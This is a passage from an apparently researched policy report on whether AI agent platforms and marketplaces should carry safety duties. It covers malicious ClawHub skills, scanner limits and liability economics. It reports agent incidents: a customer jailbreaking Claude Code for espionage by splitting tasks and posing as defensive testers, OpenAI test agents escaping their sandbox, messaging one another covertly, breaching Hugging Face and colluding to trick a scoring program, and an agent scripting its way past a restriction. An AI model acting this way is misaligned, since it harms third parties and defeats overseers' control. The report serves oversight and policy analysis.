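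The Model Context Protocol project has few people to moderate its registry, so it tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation." Anyone can report a server, but the registry does no security scanning itself. It relies mainly on the package stores that hold the code, such as npm, and on the catalogues that copy its entries, such as GitHub's.

The rule on vulnerabilities is defensible, because a registry that removed every flawed server could lose many useful ones whose authors made honest mistakes and would have fixed them. But a user who finds a vulnerable server through the registry gets no warning unless a package store or another catalogue provides one, which the policy doesn't require.

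Enforcement of the other rules also looks patchy. The policy covers servers that don't work, but more than a third of the servers in Afsar's random sample never started. Some may have needed only a password or setting that Afsar didn't have, so they may not all have broken the policy.

When the maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted" but leave its description available to any program that queries the registry. They erase the description only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful. Erasing the entry could make matters worse, because other catalogues have already copied it, and their operators can tell from the changed status that the server may be malware.

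Catalogues decide for themselves whether to drop a server that has been marked as deleted. The Model Context Protocol recommends that they keep each server's status up to date and suggests that they "may prefer" to drop deleted ones. If a server was deleted for containing malware, a catalogue that never checks its status would continue to list it. Even if every catalogue dropped it, installed copies would keep working.

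A law requiring catalogues to act on the "deleted" status within, say, a day could close part of this gap at little cost. It would depend on the maintainers finding the malware, and catalogues abroad could ignore the law.

### ClawHub before and after scanning

Koi, a security company, made the first widely cited count of malicious ClawHub skills. In late January 2026, its researcher Oren Yomtov and his own OpenClaw agent began auditing all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. They found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, just under 8%. Koi sells protection against such skills, so it benefits from alarming results, but Yomtov validated each of the first 341 findings and the company published their names for others to check.

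Other teams got very different totals:

- The 1,184 skills that investigators linked to twelve accounts by 5 February exceed both of Koi's counts.
- *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 by hand in an older copy of the marketplace. Its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, and they counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under another name.
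- *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from public ClawHub repositories and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns.

These totals reflect how often a few groups uploaded near-copies, and how thoroughly each team searched, more than the number of attackers. If twelve accounts published most of the malicious skills, banning those accounts quickly would have prevented a lot of the harm, even without a better scanner.

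In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub calculates a fingerprint of each skill's files and checks whether VirusTotal already has a result for it. If not, ClawHub uploads the files, and a language model summarises what the code does. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal considers harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

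At first the scan ran after publication, so a new skill could be available before its result arrived. OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet", since a skill can cause harm through ordinary English instructions that contain no virus. ClawHub later began checking skills before listing them and added its own reviewer, ClawScan, which uses a language model to weigh all the evidence and reach a verdict. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes another scanner, from the Chinese company Tencent. Because that scanner can't read compiled Python files, ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent fixes the problem.

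In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues studied, ClawHub had rated 206 skills malicious, 25,504 suspicious and 41,743 clean by the end of May. Malicious skills were 0.3% of the total, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit, but the two figures aren't comparable. Yomtov checked Koi's findings himself, whereas a language model produced nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts. The marketplace had grown more than twentyfold and removed many of the early malicious skills, and the snapshot contained only the latest public version of each skill. Scanning may also have contributed to the fall.

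Unit 42 looked at ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their authors after Unit 42 reported them, which suggests that the marketplace still relies partly on outside researchers. These five are only what one team found, so they can't be used to estimate how many others there were.

The large "suspicious" category is also a problem. In March, *Context Matters* (2026) reported that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory, two other marketplaces. Either many skills were dangerous or the scanners raised many false alarms. The differences are probably due largely to how each marketplace sets its scanners.

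Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in text and code, and SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. Their results rarely matched, and 82% of the 35,600 flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged 14.

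This makes it hard to write a simple rule for marketplaces. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any of the three scanners flagged, it would have blocked 15,273 skills that it judged clean. It would still have missed 50 of the 206 that it judged malicious, which ClawScan had identified from other evidence, such as where they came from. These figures assume that ClawHub's verdicts are correct, but Koc and colleagues caution that people have not confirmed them. Having people check a sample could show whether the real error rates are higher or lower.

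Test extensions have also passed marketplace scanners (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). Real malware has done so more recently. In November 2026, ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reported that an infected skill was still in a public directory after three automated services had passed it.

### When every tool is harmless

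Better scanners would not stop people from misusing tools that work as described. Suppose an employee who is leaving the plumbing firm asks the firm's agent to open the customer list, copy it into a spreadsheet and email it to a private address. The file, spreadsheet and email tools all work exactly as their authors described, so a marketplace could review each one perfectly and find nothing to remove.

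ClawHub's audits mainly check whether a skill's description, requested permissions and contents are consistent. This can catch a weather skill that reads passwords, because a weather skill has no reason to do so, but not fraud that someone later commits with a legitimate email skill.

The scanner results show that a skill's capabilities are weak evidence of intent. SkillSpector found signs that a skill could send data elsewhere in 1,196 clean skills (about 3% of that group) and 996 suspicious ones (about 4%). Many useful skills have to send data somewhere. One clean skill copied meeting notes to the user's own files and still received the highest risk score. Koc and colleagues conclude that trust depends on a skill's purpose, its authority and the setting in which the agent works, and a marketplace can't see the setting in advance.

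Two of the five skills that Unit 42 found illustrate the difficulty. One acted as a financial adviser and steered users to products through links that earned its author money. The author could change the products after people had installed the skill. The other had many agents pool their users' cryptocurrency before the launch of a new coin, in a scheme that Unit 42 considered fraudulent. Recommending products and transferring money are ordinary things for an agent to do. The harm came from who profited and, in the second case, from many agents acting together.

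Controls that act while the agent runs suit such cases better. A hosted platform could restrict combinations of permissions, so that an agent can't email an outside address without approval once it has opened the customer list. It could also monitor the sequence of tool calls and pause the agent when private data is about to leave the firm. A tool provider sees less of the sequence but can add a check at the last step, as when a bank asks the account holder to confirm a new payee.

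How much these restrictions hinder an agent depends on its job. A ban on writing to strangers wouldn't hinder the plumbing firm's invoice agent, which never needs to do it. But a sales agent writes to strangers all day, and having to ask for approval each time would defeat the purpose of using one.

Marketplaces could do a little more before listing a skill. Koc and colleagues recommend running it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and recording which tools it calls and where it sends data. They expect this to give the most accurate picture of risk but consider it expensive for a whole marketplace. It would also show only what the skill does during the test, not what a dishonest user might later ask it to do.

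The research on ClawHub provides much better evidence about scanners than about controls on running agents. Koc and colleagues argue for monitoring tool calls but didn't measure how much harm it prevents, and none of their three scanners fully observes what an agent does in use. Chen and colleagues explain where permission limits, checks during operation, human approval and rollback could fit, but their framework organises earlier research and doesn't test those controls. Their most useful point is that a failure often begins before it becomes visible. If someone gave the agent too much access during setup, the platform may be able to fix that at setup, before the agent makes any suspicious call.

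A platform that monitors the sequence of tool calls can still miss a dishonest job, because it can look identical to an honest one. The owner of the plumbing firm might email the same customer list to a new accountant, using the same three tools in the same order. As in HubSpot's case, the platform would need limits that the customer had set in advance, or it would have to check with someone other than the employee making the request.

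## Would platform duties have prevented the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In five incidents that became public in late 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems or misused them. These cases show where such controls might have applied. In one, a customer of a model developer used the agents to spy. In at least three of the others, the agents were a model developer's own. To judge a platform duty against these cases, it helps to know which intermediaries the agents passed through, what each intermediary could have seen, and who noticed or stopped the agents.

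### Espionage by a customer

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state for using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few decision points.

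The attackers coordinated the agents with their own software and used MCP servers to connect them to security-testing tools, most of them open source. No hosted agent platform appears in Anthropic's account. Marketplace reviews would probably not have helped, since security professionals use the same kinds of tools to test their clients' networks.

Anthropic was therefore the intermediary best placed to see the whole campaign, while each target could see only the attack on itself. But the attackers had split the job into small requests that looked harmless on their own, and told the model they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed the accounts it found, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities.

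A broadly written platform duty might have covered Anthropic, because it both trains Claude and supplies Claude Code. But Anthropic was already looking for misuse and some of the break-ins still succeeded, so the duty would have prevented more harm only if it had made Anthropic catch misuse faster. Identity checks on new customers might have delayed the attackers, but a state-backed group can probably obtain convincing documents. This account of the break-ins also comes from Anthropic, which doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check it against the victims' accounts.

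### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, like npm. On 11 May 2026, the security company Mend.io flagged more than 120 suspicious new packages there. According to the company's account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, Maciej Mensfeld, a Mend.io employee who is also on the RubyGems security team, removed them. Thousands of new accounts then appeared through a flaw that Mensfeld had found but not yet fixed on the live site, and they uploaded many more packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new users.

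Estimates of the flood's size vary widely. Mend.io, which sells monitoring of package stores, wrote of tens of thousands of packages. SecurityWeek reported more than 500 while sign-ups were still closed, and TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio* later gave a total of over 2,000. TecnoAndroid also reported that sign-ups stayed closed for four days and that another 88 packages arrived after they reopened, the last on 18 June.

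Mend.io assumed a person had planned the attack. In September, researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale Collective attributed it to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists their evidence. A language model seemed to have written the packages, and hundreds of them had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similarity between the two cases the most convincing evidence.

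OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal users' keys. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, and said it could not determine whether AI agents had made or published the packages. It is therefore unclear how much of the flood OpenAI's agents caused.

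RubyGems' records provide limited information about the stolen keys. In July, RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) disclosed a bug that could have given one user's key to someone else. Willison identifies it as the flaw the agents had tried to exploit. RubyGems found no sign of misuse in its access logs, but the bug was years old and the logs covered only a recent period.

RubyGems could see the packages, the accounts and how quickly both were appearing, which was enough for it to act, but not who was running the agents or why. RubyDoc.info, a separate documentation site that the agents used to fetch files from British council websites, could have seen that traffic. Only OpenAI had access to the agents' tasks, yet the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to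 find the attack in its own logs or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems.

A gatekeeper duty would probably not have made RubyGems respond much faster, since it removed the attack's first packages quickly and closed sign-ups by the next day. But a duty might have led it to limit the creation of new accounts before the attack. SecurityWeek reported that the maintainers wanted tighter limits in place before reopening sign-ups. The burden of any such duty would fall on Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems. The lack of limits had already hurt honest newcomers, who couldn't register for four days.

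The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose might have helped more. If the agents had carried one linked to OpenAI, RubyGems could have contacted the company in May. The "oai" in the package names wasn't reliable identification, because anyone can put it in a name. OpenAI would have had to attach an identifier that its agents couldn't remove.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped from the isolated test environment and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of the workers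 that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity.

No outside agent platform hosted these agents. OpenAI trained the models, set the task and ran the test environment. The agents did, however, pass through several other companies' software and services:

- **Artifactory** stores software packages for other programs to download. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, probably couldn't see what the agents were doing with it.
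- **Modal** runs customers' code on its servers. The agents took over one customer's application, which required no login, and used it as a base for the attack.
- **A storage company**, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", held files for the agents from 9 to 13 July. They used a customer's account whose credentials someone had already exposed online.
- **Hugging Face** was both a service the agents used and their target. They found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset that it hosted.

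Modal most resembles a hosted agent platform because it runs other people's software. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. Modal might have noticed unusual traffic from the customer's application, but it might have struggled to tell an attack from heavy use of a public service. A duty to warn customers about applications that anyone can access would cost platforms little, although some customers leave them open on purpose.

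The exposed credentials offered a better opportunity to prevent the break-in. If Hugging Face had found and cancelled all 14 before the agents used them, the agents would have had one fewer way in. They might still have broken in, because they also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and found other credentials elsewhere.

OpenAI had the best view of the attack and several earlier warnings. In May, its agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory in the same way, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

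On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, OpenAI discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

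Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and the pattern across those alerts revealed the attack. By the time the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

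OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a new alert inside OpenAI started the investigation that connected the two cases. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. So for several days, each company had evidence that the other lacked.

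Safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines. A platform duty to block everything that looked like hacking could hinder other victims' investigations too, unless platforms could quickly recognise those victims.

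OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, under the same title, describes about 1,200 agents in separate test environments and a coordinated effort over several days to trick the test's scoring program. A company that reviewed each agent separately could easily have missed this coordination.

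OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The PyPI package and Medicare data

In July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

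PyPI could have seen the account and the package's contents, but not that they came from a test. A scan before publication might have protected the 15 systems. Anthropic could have prevented the incident by making sure the test could not publish to the real PyPI.

The Medicare incident is much harder to assess, because the effect of a platform duty depends on who was running the agents, and that is unclear. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, lists access to Australian Medicare data among the incidents involving OpenAI's models. If OpenAI was training or testing the agents, as in the Hugging Face case, there would have been no outside agent platform to stop them, and the operator of the Medicare system would have been the main outside party able to refuse access. If a customer was running the agents on a hosted platform, that platform might have had useful logs and a chance to intervene.

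| Incident | Who ran the agents | Intermediaries on the route | What outsiders could have seen | Who noticed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Customers of Anthropic | Anthropic, as supplier of the model and coding agent | Each target could see the attack on itself | Anthropic |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | OpenAI, at least in part | RubyGems and RubyDoc.info | A surge of accounts and packages; requests to council websites | Mend.io and the RubyGems security team |
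| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Modal, a storage company and Hugging Face | Odd traffic, uploaded files and the intrusion itself | Hugging Face first; OpenAI later shut down the test |
| PyPI package, 2026 | Anthropic | PyPI | The publisher's account and the package | Anthropic disclosed it; the first to notice is unclear |
| Medicare data | OpenAI's models; the operator is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

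### What a duty could have changed

In the four incidents with a known route, the agents did not run on an outside company's agent platform. A duty covering only such platforms would have prevented none of these incidents, however well the platforms detected harm. In the formula introduced earlier, s (the share of harmful activity passing through covered platforms) would be zero for these four cases.

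In three of the four incidents, the developer was testing or training its own models. A law could extend platform duties to a company's internal agents, but it would then be regulating model developers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, one of the bills that followed these incidents, would bind developers directly.

The Hugging Face case provides some evidence that controls on running agents can work. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks certain tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run it tested from the incident. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

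These results suggest that a platform with similar controls could stop a good deal of harm from its customers' agents. But OpenAI tested its own safeguards after it knew what the attack looked like, and a new attack could be harder to recognise. OpenAI also didn't say how often auto-review would interrupt legitimate work.

An alert also has to lead to action. In June, OpenAI's staff received a warning, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. A duty to monitor would have added nothing at that point, but a duty to halt suspicious activity might have helped. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

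A hosted agent platform could follow the same rule, but pausing would be more disruptive. When OpenAI stops a test, it delays its own research. If a platform stopped the plumbing firm's invoice agent by mistake, suppliers might go unpaid, and a platform with thousands of customers could make many such mistakes.

Faster information sharing might also have reduced the harm. Package stores and model hosts did much of the detection and containment in these incidents, often without knowing whose agents were involved. A duty on developers to warn affected services as soon as they discovered unauthorised activity could have helped RubyGems, if OpenAI knew about the activity there. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

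### What the disclosed cases leave out

Five cases are a very small sample, and all of them come from two laboratories. Thezvi reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of other parties but has published only anonymised summaries. The affected websites include those of governments, universities and public bodies, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*. Thezvi also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents, so the five may be unusual even among the laboratories' own cases.

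Failures on enterprise platforms may be much less likely to become public. If an agent built on HubSpot overwrote a customer's sales records, the customer might restore them from a backup and tell nobody outside the company. HubSpot would have little commercial reason to publicise the mistake. Some customers might not realise that an agent was responsible, since many products give them little or no record of what agents do. The absence of hosted platforms from these five cases is therefore weak evidence that agents built on them rarely cause harm.

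The sample also leaves out the malicious extensions on ClawHub, which reached users through a marketplace. Including them would make marketplace duties look more useful but would not change the result for hosted platforms.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agent misbehaviour and thinks these could take weeks or months. They could fill gaps in a laboratory's own account, such as those left by the limited period OpenAI chose for the Hugging Face review. Investigators could examine failures on enterprise platforms only if someone reported them.

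## Would platforms use such duties well?

A law can order a platform company to check tools and halt dangerous agents, but the company's staff decide how strictly to do it. A company that loses business by being strict will be tempted to do too little. If it must pay whenever a tool goes wrong, it may remove too many tools. If it sells its own tools or agents, it can use safety rules against its competitors.

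### Growth against reputation

A marketplace attracts users by offering many extensions, and those users attract more authors. Identity checks and waiting periods put off some honest authors as well as criminals, so a strict marketplace can lose business to a laxer rival. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, finds that open marketplaces give people strong incentives to contribute but also expose more points to attack. Existing platforms rarely make clear who is responsible when a third-party skill causes harm, and they offer no credible certification that would reward reliable authors.

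People who build agents can resist safeguards too. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some teams building software-engineering agents hesitated to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they recognised the risks. One participant said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way past a restriction on broadcasting messages. These are individual recollections, and the participants weren't necessarily running platforms, but a platform for building agents has to please customers like them.

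Business customers with more to lose want platforms to be careful. A hospital is unlikely to rent agents from a company that has just leaked another customer's files, and a large customer can demand an audit before it signs. But reputation works only if customers can tell safe tools from dangerous ones. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) warns that skill developers can inflate their download counts. It reports that many malicious skills reached significant counts before marketplaces removed them.

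Concern for reputation can be slow to make platforms protect their users. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), reports that the early iPhone and Android systems left most user data open to app developers. Apple and Google had valuable brands to protect, but they limited that access only after several years, several privacy scandals and action by the Federal Trade Commission.

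Economic theory gives a reason to add liability where reputation falls short. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects firms with users. If a harmful firm can pay for all the damage it causes, the platform doesn't need to be liable too. If the firm can't, making the platform cover the rest gives it a reason to audit firms, block harmful ones and raise its prices to deter them. The second case could include people who publish malicious skills anonymously.

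In their model, the right amount of liability depends partly on whether users must consent to an interaction and how much of the harm they bear. The plumbing firm chose its invoice extension and would suffer if the extension failed, so it has some reason to be careful, but its suppliers, whose bank details the extension might leak, had no say in that choice.

### Safeguards that customers can switch off

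Platforms currently seem to leave much of this work to their customers. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to have built-in guardrails (software checks that block or flag unwanted actions). Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection.

*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found much the same in software development. It identified 15 controls that can force a step in the work, such as approval before anyone merges an agent's code into a project. According to the vendors' own documentation, customers can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass 13 of them. On GitHub, for example, a customer can set a rule that accepts code only from named authors. If the rule blocks GitHub's own coding agent, GitHub suggests exempting the agent.

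It can make sense to leave safeguards optional, because a sales agent that writes to strangers all day needs different limits from an invoice agent, and the customer knows what each agent does. But a small firm may never open the settings page. A duty could require platforms to turn the main safeguards on by default and record who turns them off. Experienced customers could still adapt them.

Shared technical standards leave similar gaps. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that the skill format has optional fields that some agent software enforces and other software ignores. A restriction that a skill's author declares may therefore apply in only some products. Authorization, the step that establishes what a program may access, is also optional in MCP. Genasci Smith and colleagues blame this for uneven protection across the tools that use MCP.

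### Responsibility under the contracts

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor and Replit, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers examined the documents' provisions on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated work.

All nine providers made users responsible for whether the tool's output was correct and lawful. They differed more on who pays when something goes wrong. Replit and Cursor required users to cover certain legal claims against the company. Anthropic limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. Treude criticizes the terms more broadly for treating an agent's work as the user's own, however much the agent did without supervision.

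The sample is small and covers only coding tools, not enterprise platforms such as Salesforce and Zapier. It also mixes different kinds of documents, including Google's general terms and a service guarantee from Amazon. And a contract can't show how carefully a company checks its products.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, follow the same pattern. A user of its agentic features decides what access and instructions to give them, is responsible for their actions and must supervise them as closely as suits the task. OpenAI keeps a gatekeeper's power to review, refuse or remove outside applications that connect to ChatGPT, but it has "no obligation to" do so, and people use the applications at their own risk. Anthropic also makes consumers responsible for all actions Claude takes for them.

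One of OpenAI's terms does encourage safer use. The company promises to cover its business customers if someone sues them because ChatGPT's output infringed intellectual property. Customers lose this cover if they disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant safety features. The promise wouldn't help the plumbing firm if its agent paid a fraudster, but a law or contract could extend the same bargain to other kinds of harm.

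Programmers who supply the tools accept similar terms. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) require them to cover claims against OpenAI that arise from their apps, and limit OpenAI's own liability to $100. A programmer with no money can't cover a large claim, so these terms protect OpenAI less than they seem to. The victim is also left with nobody to collect from, which is the situation in which Hua and Spier's model supports platform liability.

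### How liability can remove too many tools

Making the platform pay creates the opposite problem. Let p be the chance that a tool causes harm, L the amount the platform would then have to pay, and m the platform's earnings from the tool. A platform that considers only this money removes the tool if:

p × L > m

If L were $100,000 and m were $200 (both invented numbers), the platform would remove any tool with more than a 0.2% chance of causing harm, because 0.002 × $100,000 = $200.

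Society should tolerate more risk than a platform that is liable for the harm. Suppose the tool is worth $5,000 to its users if nothing goes wrong, including the $200 that goes to the platform, and causes $100,000 of harm if something does. If p is the probability that something goes wrong, the expected benefit is (1 − p) × $5,000 and the expected harm is p × $100,000. These are equal when p is 5,000 ÷ 105,000, so removing the tool is worthwhile for society only when p is above about 4.8%. With no liability, the platform earns its $200 whatever happens, so it never removes anything.

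| Chance of harm | Net value to society | Platform's result with full liability | Platform's result with no liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$4,895 | +$100, so it keeps the tool | +$200, so it keeps the tool |
| 1% | +$3,950 | −$800, so it removes the tool | +$200, so it keeps the tool |
| 20% | −$16,000 | −$19,800, so it removes the tool | +$200, so it keeps the tool |

Full liability gets the dangerous tool right and the 1% tool wrong. No liability does the reverse.

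Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, argues that an intermediary that must pay for all the harm but receives only a little of the benefit will remove too much. His example is Yale University, which the band Metallica sued in April 2000 because students were using its network to share music through Napster. Yale, which faced the legal risk, blocked Napster immediately afterwards, and its students lost the service, including any lawful use they made of it.

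Free extensions make the problem worse. If a marketplace earns nothing from a skill, m is zero, and any liability makes it cheaper to remove the skill than to accept even the smallest risk. Many of the tools that small businesses and hobbyists use could disappear, even if they are much more useful than dangerous.

Other costs make a platform's behaviour less extreme. If one harmful tool would lose the platform $2,000 of other business, the platform has a reason to remove tools with more than a 10% chance of harm even without liability. And if removing a popular tool would make subscribers leave, the platform would lose more than its earnings from that tool. For this reason, some lawyers and economists expect competition to prevent excessive removal. Hamdani thinks this depends on the market. An auction site that takes a share of each sale has interests close to its sellers', but a university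 that gives students free internet access does not have interests close to the students'.

A platform also has to guess p, usually from automated scans. A marketplace with $100,000 at stake has little reason to find out which warnings are false alarms. Payment companies have dropped lawful customers to avoid risk.

### Safe harbours and fair process

One of Hamdani's three proposed remedies is to keep strict liability but reduce the penalty. In the invented example, a penalty of $4,200 would make the platform remove tools above the correct threshold of 4.8%, because 200 ÷ 4,200 is about 0.048. But to set the right penalty, a regulator would have to know what each tool earns and what it is worth. This remedy also fails for free extensions, since no penalty above zero is low enough to make a marketplace keep them. Hamdani recommends reducing the penalty only where the intermediary loses money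 on each item it removes.

He also suggests regulating the relationship between the intermediary and its users so that they can bargain over risk. For example, a marketplace might keep a risky but valuable extension if its author bought insurance. That could work for a software company but not for a freelancer who gives skills away.

The third remedy is for the state to decide how much checking is enough, through negligence or act-based rules like those Huang compares. An intermediary that does the required checks avoids liability, so it has less reason to remove a useful tool. This suits agent marketplaces better, since a regulator can list basic checks more easily than it can price thousands of tools.

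A law can set such a rule through a safe harbour, which protects intermediaries from liability if they meet certain conditions. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for example, protects services such as YouTube if they don't know about an infringing file and remove it quickly once someone reports it. This could discourage services from looking for infringement, the same risk the *Prodigy* ruling created, although American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A safe harbour for marketplaces could instead depend on scanning each new version, checking publishers and acting on credible reports.

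A reporting system also needs protection against false reports. If the developer of an invoice extension falsely reports a competitor's extension as malware, the marketplace may find it easier to delete the extension than to investigate. Duties of process address this by requiring the marketplace to give the accused developer its reasons and evidence, hear a reply within a few days and restore the extension if the report was wrong. The marketplace could hide a suspicious extension in the meantime to stop a criminal from distributing it during the appeal. Warner's bill would give agent providers similar protections when large online services refuse them access.

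Process rules alone can't correct badly set liability. If explaining and reviewing each removal cost the platform $500, it would remove the tool in the earlier example when p exceeded 0.7% instead of 0.2%, still far below 4.8%. Process rules matter more when combined with a safe harbour. OpenAI already lets app developers appeal a removal, but because it reserves the right to remove an app for any reason, a developer who appeals may have no rule to rely on.

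### Gatekeepers that compete with those they check

Several companies that would have these duties also sell the products they would be judging. OpenAI's Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage agents, accepts agents that run on models from Anthropic and Google. Stanley, in *Who Governs the Agents?*, points out that this lets OpenAI see how its rivals' agents perform and where they fail. OpenAI also supplies the tests that customers use to compare agents, and Stanley stresses that it could choose measures that make its own agents look better without acting in bad faith.

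The platform may also know more about the safety of its own models than its competitors' models. OpenAI might be able to examine what happens inside an OpenAI model, but it probably sees only the outputs and tool calls of a competitor's. It could therefore have an honest reason to restrict the competitor's agents more tightly, and doing so would also help its own sales. Stanley would prefer that an independent company do the evaluations and apply the same criteria to everyone.

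OpenAI's developer terms show how hard it can be to tell safety from self-interest. They ban outside apps from carrying out money transfers or other financial transactions through ChatGPT, though the apps may send users to their own websites to pay. OpenAI's own agentic features can handle purchases, and the company offers a wallet for them. There is a good safety argument for keeping unknown programmers away from users' money, but the rule also protects OpenAI's payment business from competition.

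Tool providers can restrict outside agents too. Boulos (2025) reports in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that Amazon blocks ChatGPT, and that Salesforce, which owns Slack and sells its own agents, changed its terms to stop companies such as the AI search company Glean from using data in Slack. Boulos wants people to have a legal right to reach their accounts and data with any software they choose. He works for Imbue, which builds agent tools and would benefit from such a right. Neither he nor Stanley shows that a platform invented a safety problem to exclude a competitor, but both identify a motive to do so.

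### The case for agents that users control

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, think the answer is to reduce users' dependence on these companies. They use "platform" broadly, to include companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta as well as those that host agents. They expect such companies to control most successful agents by default, because these companies already have the users, data and money. A shopping company's agent could favour its owner's products. It would also learn so much about the user over the years that switching to another agent would be hard.

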